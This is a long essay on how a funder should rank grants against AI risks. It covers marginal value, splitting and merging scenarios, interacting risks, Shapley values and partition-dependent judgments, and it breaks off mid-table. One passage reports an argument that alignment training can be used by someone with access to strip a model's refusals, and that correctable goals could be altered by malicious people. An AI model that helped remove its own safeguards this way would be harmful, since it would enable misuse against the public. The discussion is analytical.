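The funder in the $90 million example could also consider a sixth intervention, a campaign for licensing rules that allow only a few firms to train the most advanced AI models. Per $1 million, it reduces takeover risk by 1 unit, biological misuse by 4 and cyber misuse by 2, but it raises the risk of a coup by 5 because those few firms become more powerful. Its total is 1 + 4 + 2 − 5 = 2 units. It ranks last, so the funder still makes the same three grants and gets 570 units.

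With three budgets and managers who count only their own categories, the misuse manager counts 4 + 2 = 6 units for licensing and 5 for DNA screening, and switches to licensing. This raises that manager's total from 150 units to 180 but lowers the total across all categories from 450 to 360. Licensing adds 150 units of coup risk, while the power-concentration manager's coup safeguards remove only 120, so the two grants together increase coup risk by 30 units.

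With four budgets the total stays at 405. The biological-misuse manager values licensing at 4 and still prefers DNA screening at 5, while the cyber manager values licensing at 2 and still prefers cyber defence at 3. The same split that reduced the total by 45 units earlier prevents a loss of 90 here. Dividing the money more finely is therefore not always worse, and a funder can't tell from the number of categories alone whether the budgets will do harm.

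AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for developer licensing. An older article, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, objects that successful lobbying would give AI companies even more power in policy debates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for a more drastic idea. Merging the development of human-level AI into a single project would ease the competitive pressure to neglect safety, but it could make it easier for a few people to gain too much power.

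The United States has come close to licensing the release of models, if not their training. In June 2026 the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos, which followed concerns about hacking, may have been legitimate. But it objects that the president now controls which models companies may release, under rules that the public can't read. A president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. Most of the added power here goes to the government instead of the licensed firms, and the think tank describes possible abuses, not documented ones.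 This supports giving licensing a negative number in the coup column, but doesn't establish how large that number should be.

Funders can sometimes change an intervention to remove most of its harm. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict dangerous models temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. If limits like these reduced the harm in the coup column from 5 units to 1, licensing would be worth 6 in total, the same as alignment research and more than DNA screening. A misuse manager who ignores coups would have no reason to pay for the limits, since licensing scores 6 for misuse with or without them.

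Alignment research may also have a harmful side effect that is not counted in its row of the table. A would-be dictator has little use for an AI system that nobody can control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse because they make AI systems more predictable and useful to whoever directs them. The methods they discuss include training a model on feedback from people or another AI. A developer can use this training to make a model refuse harmful requests, but someone else with sufficient access can use it to remove those refusals. Some safety researchers also want AI systems to let people correct their goals, which could allow malicious people to change those goals.

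Suppose these effects subtract 1 unit through biological misuse and 2 through coups. Alignment research would then be worth 3 units instead of 6, and the funder should replace it with coup safeguards. The new grants yield 510 units, against 480 if the funder keeps alignment research. A misalignment manager who counts only takeovers would still value alignment research at 6 units and keep funding it.

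Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter speculative, and they don't think all safety research has this problem. Work on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, may not have such a direct path to misuse. A funder who estimated the two separately might keep funding robustness at 6 units and stop funding the feedback methods at 3.

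## When does relabelling the risks leave the ranking unchanged?

Renaming categories and splitting or merging scenarios leave a ranking by marginal value unchanged if the funder does the arithmetic correctly. Adding a possibility that nobody had considered can change the ranking.

Renaming is the simplest case. It leaves the ranking unchanged because the marginal value of an intervention depends on *p*(*s*), *r*(*s*) and the cost, none of which includes the name of a category. If the funder moves coups from "power concentration" to "misuse", both subtotals change, but weight security is still worth 8 risk units per $1 million. A funder that counts a coup at half weight, because it considers coups less bad than other catastrophes, has to attach the discount to coups themselves. If it attaches the discount to the heading "power concentration", moving coups to another heading removes it.

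Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use a trip to the cinema to explain the difference between splitting possibilities and adding them. You don't know which film is showing, but you expect it to be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If you realize that the language could be easy or hard to follow, you split possibilities already on your list. Realizing that the film could be a drama adds a possibility your list had left out.

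The weight-security example gave a 73% probability to "none of these" dangers, with no chance of catastrophe. Suppose the funder now realizes that AI could start a war between major powers, and gives such a war a 2% probability and a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe. Total risk rises from 9.4% to 10.4%, and projects to prevent such a war, which had seemed worthless, enter the ranking. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* argues that becoming aware of something new is a kind of refinement, so on this view the war was already within "none of these". But total risk stays the same only if the funder had allowed for surprises by giving "none of these" about a 1.4% chance of catastrophe instead of zero.

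### Why splitting a scenario changes nothing

Suppose the funder splits scenario *s* into two parts, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that can't both happen. The probability of the whole is the sum of the probabilities of its parts:

*p*(*s*) = *p*(*s*₁) + *p*(*s*₂)

The chance of catastrophe in the whole is the average for the parts, weighted by their probabilities:

*r*(*s*) = [*p*(*s*₁) × *r*(*s*₁) + *p*(*s*₂) × *r*(*s*₂)] ÷ *p*(*s*)

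Multiplying both sides of the second equation by *p*(*s*) gives:

*p*(*s*) × *r*(*s*) = *p*(*s*₁) × *r*(*s*₁) + *p*(*s*₂) × *r*(*s*₂)

The left side is what the scenario added to total risk before the split, and the right side is what its parts add afterwards. The rest of the sum is unchanged, so *R* is the same. The same steps work for the world with the intervention, using the probabilities that would hold in that world. Neither the difference between the two values of *R* nor the cost changes, so the marginal value stays the same. Reading the equations in the other direction proves the result for merging.

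For example, the funder could merge the two kinds of misuse from the weight-security example:

| Scenario | *p*(*s*) | *r*(*s*) | Contribution to total risk | Fall in total risk from the $1 million grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 4% | 40% | 1.6% | 2 in a million |
| Cyber misuse | 8% | 10% | 0.8% | 2 in a million |
| Both, merged | 12% | 20% | 2.4% | 4 in a million |

The averaging rule is a standard part of decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a general version from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the desirability of a proposition is a weighted average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true. For example, one can divide "it is raining" coarsely, by whether one goes to the beach, or finely, by millimetres of rain per hour.

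The proof also covers two funders with completely different lists. Suppose one sorts futures by which danger comes first and the other by decade. They can combine the lists into scenarios such as "a coup comes first, in the 2030s". Merging scenarios in the combined list produces each original list, so both originals give the same *R*, provided the funders agree on the probabilities in the combined list.

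Philosophers call this property partition invariance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a decision rule needs it because otherwise an option could be best under one accurate description of a problem but not under another, so being best under one of them would not be enough to make it the right choice. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, adds the practical reason that people with limited time and information need to be free to describe a problem in whatever way helps them think about it. For example, a funder with good evidence about biological misuse but little about coups can split biological misuse into many narrower risks and keep coups as a single category.

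### Overlapping scenarios

The proof requires that no two scenarios overlap. A funder might put the risk from misuse at 3% and the risk from power concentration at 2%, with both figures including the same 1% risk of a company-led coup. Adding the two figures counts the coup twice and gives 5%, when the total is 4%. The funder can avoid this mistake by listing three separate scenarios: the company-led coup at 1%, other misuse at 2% and other power concentration at 1%.

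Double counting can also change the ranking. In the $90 million example, coup safeguards were worth 4 units per $1 million. If the funder counts every coup under both misuse and power concentration, coup safeguards appear to be worth 8 and rank above alignment research (6) and DNA screening (5). The funder then pays for coup safeguards instead of DNA screening and buys 540 units instead of 570.

The shared percentage point could also be the chance that two separate catastrophes both happen, one from misuse and the other an unrelated coup. The total is still 4%, but preventing misuse would lower it by less. If the shared point is a single coup, a programme that prevented all misuse would prevent that coup too, lowering the total from 4% to 1%. With two separate catastrophes, the coup would still happen, so the programme would lower the total only to 2%.

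### Wrong weights

Merging also gives the wrong result if the funder takes a simple average of 40% and 10%. That average is 25%, so the merged misuse scenario would appear to contribute 3% to total risk instead of 2.4%.

Averaging the biological and cyber scenarios without weighting them by probability overstates the value of DNA screening most. Each $1 million spent on screening lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.0125 percentage points in the biological scenario and has no effect in the cyber scenario. Biological misuse makes up a third of the merged scenario's probability, so the correct average is about 0.0042 points, which gives the usual 5 risk units. A simple average gives 0.00625 points, or 7.5 units, which ranks DNA screening above alignment research. A funder with $60 million would then buy weight security and DNA screening, worth 390 units, instead of weight security and alignment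 research, worth 420.

The chance of catastrophe in a merged scenario must lie between the chances in its parts. Checking this is quick but catches only large errors, since the mistaken 25% passes.

The weight a funder gives a risk may also differ from the sum of the weights it gives the risk's parts. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, model a decision-maker who weights explicitly listed events and allows such differences. Such a funder might give misuse 12% as a single item but give its two parts 15% between them. Splitting misuse would then make every project against it look more valuable.

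### Interventions that change the probabilities

Suppose $1 million of coup safeguards discourages a few would-be plotters and lowers the probability of the coup scenario from 5% to 4.999%, while the probability of "none of these" rises by the same amount. The chance of catastrophe if the coup scenario happens is still 40%, so total risk falls by 0.001 × 40% = 0.0004 percentage points, or 4 risk units. A funder who kept using the old 5% would calculate that the safeguards were worth nothing.

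This error can make every intervention look worthless. Suppose the funder lists only two scenarios, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". The chance of catastrophe is 100% in the first and 0% in the second, whatever anyone funds, so an intervention can help only by changing the probabilities of the scenarios. A funder who holds those probabilities fixed will value every grant at zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis made the general point in 1981 that if people group possible worlds by how good they are and keep the probabilities fixed, every act has the same expected utility. The encyclopedia also describes a student who reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass or fail, forgetting that studying makes him more likely to pass.

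A merged scenario can hide the same mistake. If a grant moves 0.001 percentage points of probability from biological to cyber misuse, the merged scenario still has a probability of 12%. But the chance that it leads to catastrophe falls slightly, because cyber misuse, which is less dangerous, now makes up more of it. The grant is worth 3 risk units, but a funder who kept the old weights would value it at zero.

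Alternatively, the funder can describe the scenarios so that its grants don't affect their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a smoker deciding whether to quit. Smoking changes how likely each possible lifespan is, so instead of lifespans the smoker can list the ways their body might react to smoking, which the decision doesn't affect. A funder could replace "somebody attempts a coup" with "somebody would attempt a coup if nothing discouraged them". Coup safeguards would then leave *p*(*s*) unchanged and lower *r*(*s*), and they would still be worth 4 units.

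The new probabilities should reflect what the grant causes. If a funder pays for more DNA screening whenever an attack seems likely, attacks may be more common in years when it makes such grants, but that is no reason to think the screening causes them.

### Rules that don't maximize expected value

The proof shows that *R* stays the same, so it applies only to rules that depend on *R*. One popular alternative is to tackle the largest risk first. In the weight-security example, takeover contributes 5 percentage points to total risk and coups contribute 2, so a funder following this rule would choose alignment research. Suppose the funder splits takeover into three equally likely and equally dangerous routes, each contributing about 1.7 points. Coups are then the largest risk listed, so the funder would choose coup safeguards, even though they are worth 4 units per $1 million and alignment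 research is worth 6.

Bradley points out that giving every scenario equal weight has the same defect. Some risk-averse rules can also depend on how finely the funder divides the scenarios.

### How category budgets can match the ranking

Category budgets don't have to depend on how the risks are divided into categories. Suppose the five interventions in the $90 million example start at the same values as before, but each value now falls by 0.1 units for every $1 million spent. Weight security, for example, starts at 8 and falls to 7 after $10 million. The best allocation is then $45 million for weight security, $25 million for alignment research, $15 million for DNA screening, $5 million for coup safeguards and nothing for cyber defence. At that point the next $1 million would be worth 3.5 units in any of the four funded interventions, but only 3 in cyber defence. The total is 460 units.

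Now suppose the funder starts with three equal budgets, classifies weight security under misalignment, and tells its managers to count effects in every scenario. Each manager spends $30 million as well as possible, for a total of 380 units. The next $1 million would add 5.5 units in misalignment, 2.5 in misuse and 1 in power concentration, so moving $1 million from power concentration to misalignment gains about 4.5 units. If the funder keeps moving money until the last dollar does equal good in every category that still has money, it reaches the 460-unit allocation.

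Where the funder files weight security affects the final budgets but not the grants:

| Category containing weight security | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Risk units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | $70 million | $15 million | $5 million | 460 |
| Misuse | $25 million | $60 million | $5 million | 460 |
| Power concentration | $25 million | $15 million | $50 million | 460 |

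Misuse gets four times as much in the second row as in the first, but every intervention receives the same amount in all three rows. If the funder splits misuse, the money for DNA screening moves to the biological budget, and the cyber budget gets only the money for weight security, if anything.

Let *W*(*b*) be the largest risk reduction that a category can achieve with a budget of *b*. Choosing the best budgets for the categories, and then the best grants within each budget, gives the same result as choosing the best grants directly, because any set of grants implies a set of budgets. When *W* has diminishing returns in every category, a funder who can't gain by moving a small amount of money can't gain by moving a large amount either, so equal marginal values are enough to identify the best allocation. The harm in the earlier examples came from fixing each category's share of the budget,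 not from categories alone. Rethink Priorities likewise criticizes treating the division between causes as fixed while optimizing within each cause.

At least one large funder, Coefficient Giving (known as Open Philanthropy until 2025), tries to work this way. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a single minimum standard for grants in different areas. A grant should produce about 2,000 times its cost in social value, which is roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. If one area has too few grants above this bar and another has more than its budget can cover, Coefficient Giving can advise donors to shift money between them until the last dollar does about equal good in each.

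Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, gives the example of a grantmaker choosing between malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. Preventive malaria medicine costs $5 to $6.50 per child per year. The grantmaker would fund malaria first, starting with the cheapest ways to save lives, until another dollar there saved no more children than a dollar spent on cancer. A large enough grantmaker might fund both, with much more going to malaria. Both sources mainly describe work on global health, where funders can count deaths and years of healthy life. Funders of work on AI risk have much less to measure, so they will find it harder to tell when another dollar would do equal good in either area.

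### When equal marginal values are not enough

The argument assumes that the funder can divide its spending finely and that returns diminish. Some projects, like the secure weight module, achieve nothing until they are complete, so the funder has to judge them by their total value and cost. A category's budget may be too small for such a project. If the project costs $40 million and the category has only $30 million, the manager can't pay for it alone.

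For the ranking to stay unchanged, the effects of different grants also have to add up, which they don't always do. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) considers independent risks that humanity must all survive, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one. If two such chances are 4% and 40%, the overall chance is 1.6%. Raising the first to 9% gives 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%, although the second improvement looks much larger. Made separately, the improvements add 2 and 1.6 percentage points, but made together they add 5.6, bringing the overall chance to 7.2%.

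The funder can still look for equal marginal values, but the managers can't estimate them separately. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 50% and 60%, and each rises by half a percentage point per $1 million. With $60 million, the best choice is to spend $40 million on the first and $20 million on the second, which brings both to 70% and overall survival to 49%. Another $1 million spent on either risk would then add 0.35 points to overall survival. But neither manager can calculate that figure without knowing the chance of surviving the other manager's risk.

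People seem to find such problems difficult. When Elga and colleagues asked 783 people to divide a hypothetical $100 million among three risks, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The interaction between risks matters much less when the risks are small. If two independent risks are 5% and 10%, cutting the 5% risk by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.9 points, and cutting the 10% risk by the same amount lowers it by 0.95.

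### Invariance is not accuracy

A ranking can stay the same however the risks are labelled and still be wrong. Coefficient Giving describes a $350,000 grant for a cheap, portable scanner that detects lead in paint. It estimated that the project would reduce the world's total harm from lead by 0.16%, which made the grant worth around 6,500 times its cost, well above the bar of 2,000. Filing the grant under health, pollution or regulation would not change that figure. But if the true reduction were a tenth as large, the grant would be worth only about 650 times its cost, and the organisation would have wrongly placed it above the bar under all three headings.

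Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its estimates often rely on small studies, that it can miss important harms and benefits, and that modelling can give too much weight to whatever is easy to measure. Relabelling fixes none of these problems, although it can expose some arithmetic errors. If weight security is worth 8 units when misuse is counted as one scenario and 8.5 when it is split into two, the funder has made a mistake. An estimate that stays at 8 is consistent but may still be far from the truth.

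## Does the ranking depend on what counts as one intervention?

In the $90 million example, each intervention's value did not depend on what else the funder paid for. Often it does, and then the ranking can change with how the funder divides the work into interventions.

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks of extinction, one of 20% and one of 50%. The chance of surviving both is 80% × 50% = 40%.

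| What the funder removes | Chance of survival | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | – |
| The 20% risk | 50% | 10 points |
| The 50% risk | 80% | 40 points |
| Both risks | 100% | 60 points |

The two separate gains add up to only 50 points. The other 10 come from the 10% of futures in which both catastrophes would happen, where preventing just one saves nobody.

The marginal value of removing the 20% risk therefore depends on whether the 50% risk is still there. It is 10 points while the 50% risk remains and 20 points once that risk is gone. A funder that wants at least 15 points for its money should pay only if somebody else is dealing with the 50% risk.

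### Catastrophes that make people poorer

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) examines which catastrophes a society should avert when doing so costs a large share of its consumption. In its simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date, and each will halve consumption then. Welfare is −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later), so a given loss lowers welfare more when people are poorer. Consumption today is 1. If nobody acts, it will later be 1/4, and welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5.

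Society would give up at most 40% of its consumption in both periods to avert one of the catastrophes. That would leave it with 0.6 today and 0.3 later, and welfare would be −5 again. Averting one actually costs 35%, so each project looks worthwhile.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
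| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting both catastrophes is better than averting neither, but averting only one is better still. Once one is averted, people in the future will be richer, so protecting their consumption matters less. Averting the other is then worth only a third of consumption, less than the 35% it costs.

Martin and Pindyck also give an example with three catastrophes. A large project, which averts one of them, costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it. Two small projects each cost a fifth and are worth three eighths. After converting these figures into gains and losses of utility, Martin and Pindyck score any set of projects with one formula:

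score = (1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ product of (1 + cost) for each project

In these units the large project has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and each small project has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

| Projects | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| One small | 1.28 |
| Large | 1.33 |
| Large and one small | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Both small | 1.41 |

A society that starts with the best single project chooses the large one, adds a small one and stops at 1.39. It can reach 1.41 only by giving up the large project. Martin and Pindyck conclude that choosing projects one after another is not optimal.

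The example is less of a problem for ranking by value for money. The large project has 2 units of benefit per unit of cost and each small project has 2.4, so a society that ranked by this ratio would fund both small projects first. Adding the large one would then lower the score, so the society would stop there, with the best set.

Martin and Pindyck apply the formula to seven real threats, using numbers they call very rough. With moderate risk aversion, society should avert five of the seven and accept the risk of earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With higher risk aversion, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, even though averting each of those three is worth more than it costs on its own.

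In this model the utility benefits add up, while the costs multiply. A government considering spending several per cent of national income on each threat should account for this. A foundation with a fixed budget has less reason to, because its spending barely changes the world's consumption. It can look for the set of projects within its budget that has the largest total benefit.

### How other risks change a project's value

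In the simplest example, society would pay up to 33% of its consumption to avert one catastrophe if it were the only one, and up to 40% if the second also existed. Martin and Pindyck explain that a background risk leaves people with less to consume, so a further percentage loss is smaller in absolute terms, but each unit lost matters more to them. The second effect is stronger if risk aversion, as economists usually measure it, is above 1. At exactly 1 the effects cancel, and society can judge each project alone.

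When risks are fatal, background risk lowers a project's value, just as the 50% risk halved the value of removing the 20% risk. In *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) studied how much a person would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, other risks of death reduce that amount. The reduction can be substantial when the other risks are large and is negligible when they are small. *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay* (2024) describes this work and calls the reduction a "why bother" effect.

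People who are likely to die may also pay more for a small improvement in their chances, because they probably won't live to spend what they save. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) call this the "dead anyway" effect. It concerns what the money is worth to the person, whereas the "why bother" effect concerns how much the money improves their chance of survival. A funder that has already set aside money to reduce risk can ignore the "dead anyway" effect when it compares projects.

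A catastrophe that kills only some people is different again, since the survivors can still become poorer. Martin and Pindyck estimate that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of its consumption to avert major pandemics, and that part of this figure is due to the background threat of economic disasters. A funder therefore has to ask whether anyone would be left to suffer the other loss. A high risk of takeover by AI systems makes preventing a later economic collapse less valuable if the takeover would kill everybody, but could make it more valuable if the takeover would leave people alive but poor.

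### When a small funder can ignore these effects

Martin and Pindyck show why small projects are easier to rank. The combined effect of two projects is approximately the sum of their separate effects, plus terms that multiply the size of one spending decision by the size of another or by itself. These products are tiny when every project is small. For example, if one grant lowers an extinction risk by 180 in a million and another lowers an independent risk by 150 in a million, the correction for their interaction is 0.00018 × 0.00015, or about 0.03 in a million, which is too small to matter given how imprecisely funders can estimate the value of their grants.

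The funder still has to account for the risks that other people leave in place. If the 20% and 50% risks both remain, a small cut in the 20% risk raises the overall chance of survival by half as much as the cut, while an equal cut in the 50% risk raises it by 80% as much. A small funder can weight its reductions in the two risks by 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, then add up the effects of its grants.

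These weights matter little when the risks are small, like the earlier risks of 5% and 10%. Elga, who co-wrote the study in which people divided $100 million among three risks, gives an example with a larger risk. If the chances of surviving two risks are 80% and 99%, raising the 80% slightly adds about 24% more to the overall chance of survival than raising the 99% by the same amount. Elga calls the difference modest when every risk is below 10%. Many AI safety funders think some risks are well above 10%, so they should probably include the weights.

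Many small projects can also have a large combined effect. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, a society faces many identical catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Every project passes when judged alone, but with moderate risk aversion the society should avert only 17 of the catastrophes, however many there are. In *Averting Catastrophes*, an earlier working-paper version, Martin and Pindyck (2014) point out that in the example with one large and two small projects, society should fund all three if every cost and benefit were divided by a large enough number.

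All of this assumes projects affect each other only through the overall level of risk or wealth. But some cheap projects depend on each other directly, and a small funder can't ignore that.

### Bundling and splitting

Suppose the funder with $90 million can also prepare vaccines against engineered viruses. Designing the vaccines costs $10 million, and a factory to make them costs another $10 million. The design and the factory together reduce risk by 140 units, but neither reduces it alone. Nobody else will provide either one, and the programme does not interact with the other interventions.

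The rank of design and factory depends on how the funder lists them and on what other donors have built, even when the facts about viruses and vaccines stay the same. If the funder lists them separately and values each alone, both are worth zero and rank last. If it lists them as one intervention, the programme is worth 7 units per $1 million and ranks between weight security (8) and alignment research (6). If another donor has already built the factory, design alone is worth 14 units per $1 million and ranks first.

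Bundling can also hide a difference in quality. An organisation might apply for $20 million to run two unrelated projects that cost $10 million each, one worth 10 units per $1 million and the other worth 2. Together they average 6, so the package ranks above DNA screening at 5. A funder that pays for the package gets 120 units. If it can pay for only the better project and spend the other $10 million on DNA screening, it gets 150. An organisation that wants the full $20 million therefore has a reason to present the projects as inseparable.

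When the funder can't buy part of a project, ranking by value per dollar can fail even if the effects add up. Suppose the budget is $30 million. One project costs $10 million and is worth 8 units per $1 million, and another costs $30 million and is worth 6. A funder that follows the ranking buys the cheaper project, gets 80 units, and has $20 million left that it can't use. The more expensive project would have given it 180 units. If that project could be split into three equal, useful parts, the funder could buy the cheaper project and two of the parts, for a total of 200 units.

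Martin and Pindyck similarly found that the best choice depends on whether society can fund part of a project. In a footnote, they compare a cheap project, with a benefit of 8 and a cost of 0.4, with an expensive one that has a benefit of 36 and a cost of 4. The cheap project has more than twice the benefit per unit of cost. But if each project is all or nothing, society should choose only the expensive one, which scores 7.4 against 6.4 for the cheap one. If society can fund part of a project, it should fund all of the cheap one and about 37% of the expensive one, which scores 8.8. Under the cost function they use for partial projects, society can rank projects by benefit relative to cost, but how far down the list it should go still depends on the other projects.

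Splitting a project can also make it look more valuable. Suppose society has risk aversion of 2 and would give up 60% of its consumption to eliminate some catastrophe. By Martin and Pindyck's formula, it would give up about 43% to halve the rate at which the catastrophe occurs. If two teams each offer to remove half of the original risk, and the government values each offer as if it were the only one, the two together appear to be worth 86% of consumption instead of 60%. Adding the benefits in utility avoids this error, because in their model each half provides half of the total benefit.

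As with the two kinds of misuse, merging nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism into one catastrophe leaves the total danger in this model unchanged. Martin and Pindyck suggest merging them if one policy would prevent both and keeping them separate if each needs its own, so that each catastrophe corresponds to one project society has to decide on.

### Comparing whole portfolios

The most direct remedy is to compare complete lists of grants instead of valuing each intervention separately. In the vaccine example, the funder would compare a list that includes both the design and the factory with lists that include one or neither. The funder would choose the same list whether it counted the design and the factory as one intervention or two.

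The best list spends $20 million on vaccines, $30 million each on weight security and alignment research, and the last $10 million on DNA screening. It is worth 610 units, compared with 570 for the original three grants.

Elga and colleagues similarly recommend showing decision-makers several complete ways to divide the money, each with its estimated effect on the chance that any catastrophe happens. In their second experiment, some participants were told by what factor the whole budget would multiply the chance of surviving each risk, which is the information they needed to divide the money well. They chose no better than participants who had to work it out. Elga and colleagues did not test whether this approach would improve decisions, and their participants were members of the public, so the advice is plausible but unproven.

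The number of possible portfolios also grows quickly. *N* all-or-nothing projects can form 2<sup>*N*</sup> sets, which is 32 for five projects and more than a million for 20. Martin and Pindyck shorten the search by discarding any project that costs at least as much as it is worth alone. This is safe in their model because the utility benefits add up, but it would be a mistake with the vaccines, where the design and the factory are each worthless alone. A funder can instead search for combinations only among projects that plausibly affect each other, and rank the rest individually.

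The list of projects still matters when funders compare portfolios. If an applicant offers two projects only as a package, or nobody considers funding half of a programme, some useful portfolios are left out of the comparison.

### Averaging over orders of funding

A funder that wants one number per intervention could use the Shapley value, which is the intervention's average value over all the orders in which the interventions might be funded. The two extinction risks can be removed in two orders. Removing the 20% risk adds 10 points if it is done first and 20 if it is done second, so its Shapley value is 15. Removing the 50% risk adds 40 or 50, so its Shapley value is 45. The two values add up to 60, the gain from removing both risks.

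Shapley values depend on what the list counts as one item. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in payments to people who supply training data for AI models. If two suppliers are both necessary to produce any value, each gets half of it. If one of them registers under two names and divides the data so that both parts are necessary, each of the three names gets a third, so that supplier gets two thirds. With *k* names, the supplier gets *k*/(*k* + 1) of the total. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can always give every listed name its exact Shapley value and also ensure that nobody gains by splitting.

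The same thing can happen with grants. Design and factory each have a Shapley value of 70 units, or 7 units per $1 million, so the funder buys both. Suppose the funder instead lists the factory as two interventions, a building and a set of machines, which cost $5 million each and are both necessary. Design, building and machines each get a third of the 140 units. Building and machines are now worth about 9.3 units per $1 million and rank first, while design is worth about 4.7 and falls below DNA screening. The funder builds and equips the factory but runs out of money before it can fund vaccine design.

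| How the funder lists the vaccine programme | Parts it buys | Risk units from $90 million |
|---|---|---|
| Design and factory, each valued alone | None | 570 |
| One programme | All | 610 |
| Design and factory, with Shapley values | All | 610 |
| Design, building and machines, with Shapley values | Building and machines | 520 |

Splitting the factory lowered the value of design, although the design work had not changed. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes the same defect in methods that value groups of training data, where regrouping the rest of the data can change a group's value.

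Other ways of averaging have other biases. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every combination of the other projects instead of every order. In Burnat and Davidson's example with two necessary suppliers, splitting one of them in two leaves the combined value of its parts at one half, but splitting it in three lowers that value to three eighths. A funder using this method would undervalue a necessary project because it was described in more detail.

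Burnat and Davidson group items that evidence shows to be copies or near-copies, then value the groups. This works well against people who submit the same data many times. They admit that similarity can't be used to detect when a supplier has divided a dataset into parts that don't resemble each other. A building doesn't resemble a set of machines either, so the funder would have to decide for itself that they belong together.

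Even with a sensible list of interventions, Shapley values are better for dividing credit than for choosing grants. If the funder had only $10 million, vaccine design would look like a good purchase at a Shapley value of 7 units per $1 million, but it would achieve nothing without a factory.

### When a cause becomes an intervention

Rice's worry about the size of cause areas can apply to interventions too. A reader raised a version of it in a comment on a 2025 Rethink Priorities post that classified research on how to do the most good. The post separated work that compares causes from work that compares interventions within a cause. The reader pointed out that one can split animal welfare into farmed and wild animals, then wild animals into vertebrates and invertebrates, and so on until the "causes" are what most people would call interventions. If so, causes and interventions don't fundamentally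 differ, and the amount of research that counts as comparing causes depends on how finely one divides them.

Rethink Priorities agreed that the distinction would disappear in practice if each cause were as narrow as malaria nets in Uganda. But it thought narrower units call for a different kind of judgment. An analyst can study the details of a particular campaign and estimate its cost-effectiveness, but "animals" as a whole contains too many different projects for a meaningful estimate. Smaller causes would mostly have to be judged by general features, since most would still contain a mixture of projects.

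Rethink Priorities also argued that dividing causes more finely would not by itself produce the missing comparisons. People who compare plant-based meat with corporate campaigns are still not comparing either with nuclear security. The reader replied that almost any two causes share some wider heading, and gave the example of present and future people, who both come under "human welfare" even though comparing them seems to be a real comparison between causes. Rethink Priorities accepted the tension and said that several ways of using the words might be equally reasonable in such cases.

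The reader then suggested that researchers could combine partial rankings into a complete one. For example, if farmed animals rank above present people and wild animals rank above farmed animals, then wild animals rank above present people. This works if the partial rankings overlap and use the same standard. Rethink Priorities doubted that they usually meet both conditions. Research within a cause often includes no estimate of cost-effectiveness, different causes need different moral assumptions, and specialists in one field may demand stronger evidence than specialists in another.

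These replies seem right that a rough distinction is useful, but they don't identify the smallest unit a ranking should use. Ranking malaria nets in Uganda district by district would help a funder if malaria is much worse in some districts than in others. If a single warehouse serves every district, though, each district judged alone might look too expensive, even when the whole programme is a bargain.

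## Do people's estimates change with the list of scenarios?

Splitting a scenario leaves the ranking unchanged only if the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole. But people usually estimate those probabilities by judgment, and those who estimate a risk in two parts tend to give a higher total than those who estimate it as a whole.

Psychologists call this *partition dependence*, the tendency of judgments or allocations to change when someone groups the same possibilities differently. It affects how people judge probabilities and how they divide money, so a funder that sets category budgets by judgment faces both problems. Ranking interventions avoids the problem with dividing money, because nobody has to decide how much to give each category. However, *p*(*s*) and *r*(*s*) are still judged probabilities, so the list of scenarios can change them and therefore the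 ranking.

### Cars that won't start

In the classic experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), college students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures each heading caused. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. For 93 students, the diagram listed six problems (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh heading, "all other problems". Two other groups, of 29 and 26, saw diagrams with three of the six problems missing. These students should have moved the missing problems' share to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

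| Group | Problems left out | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
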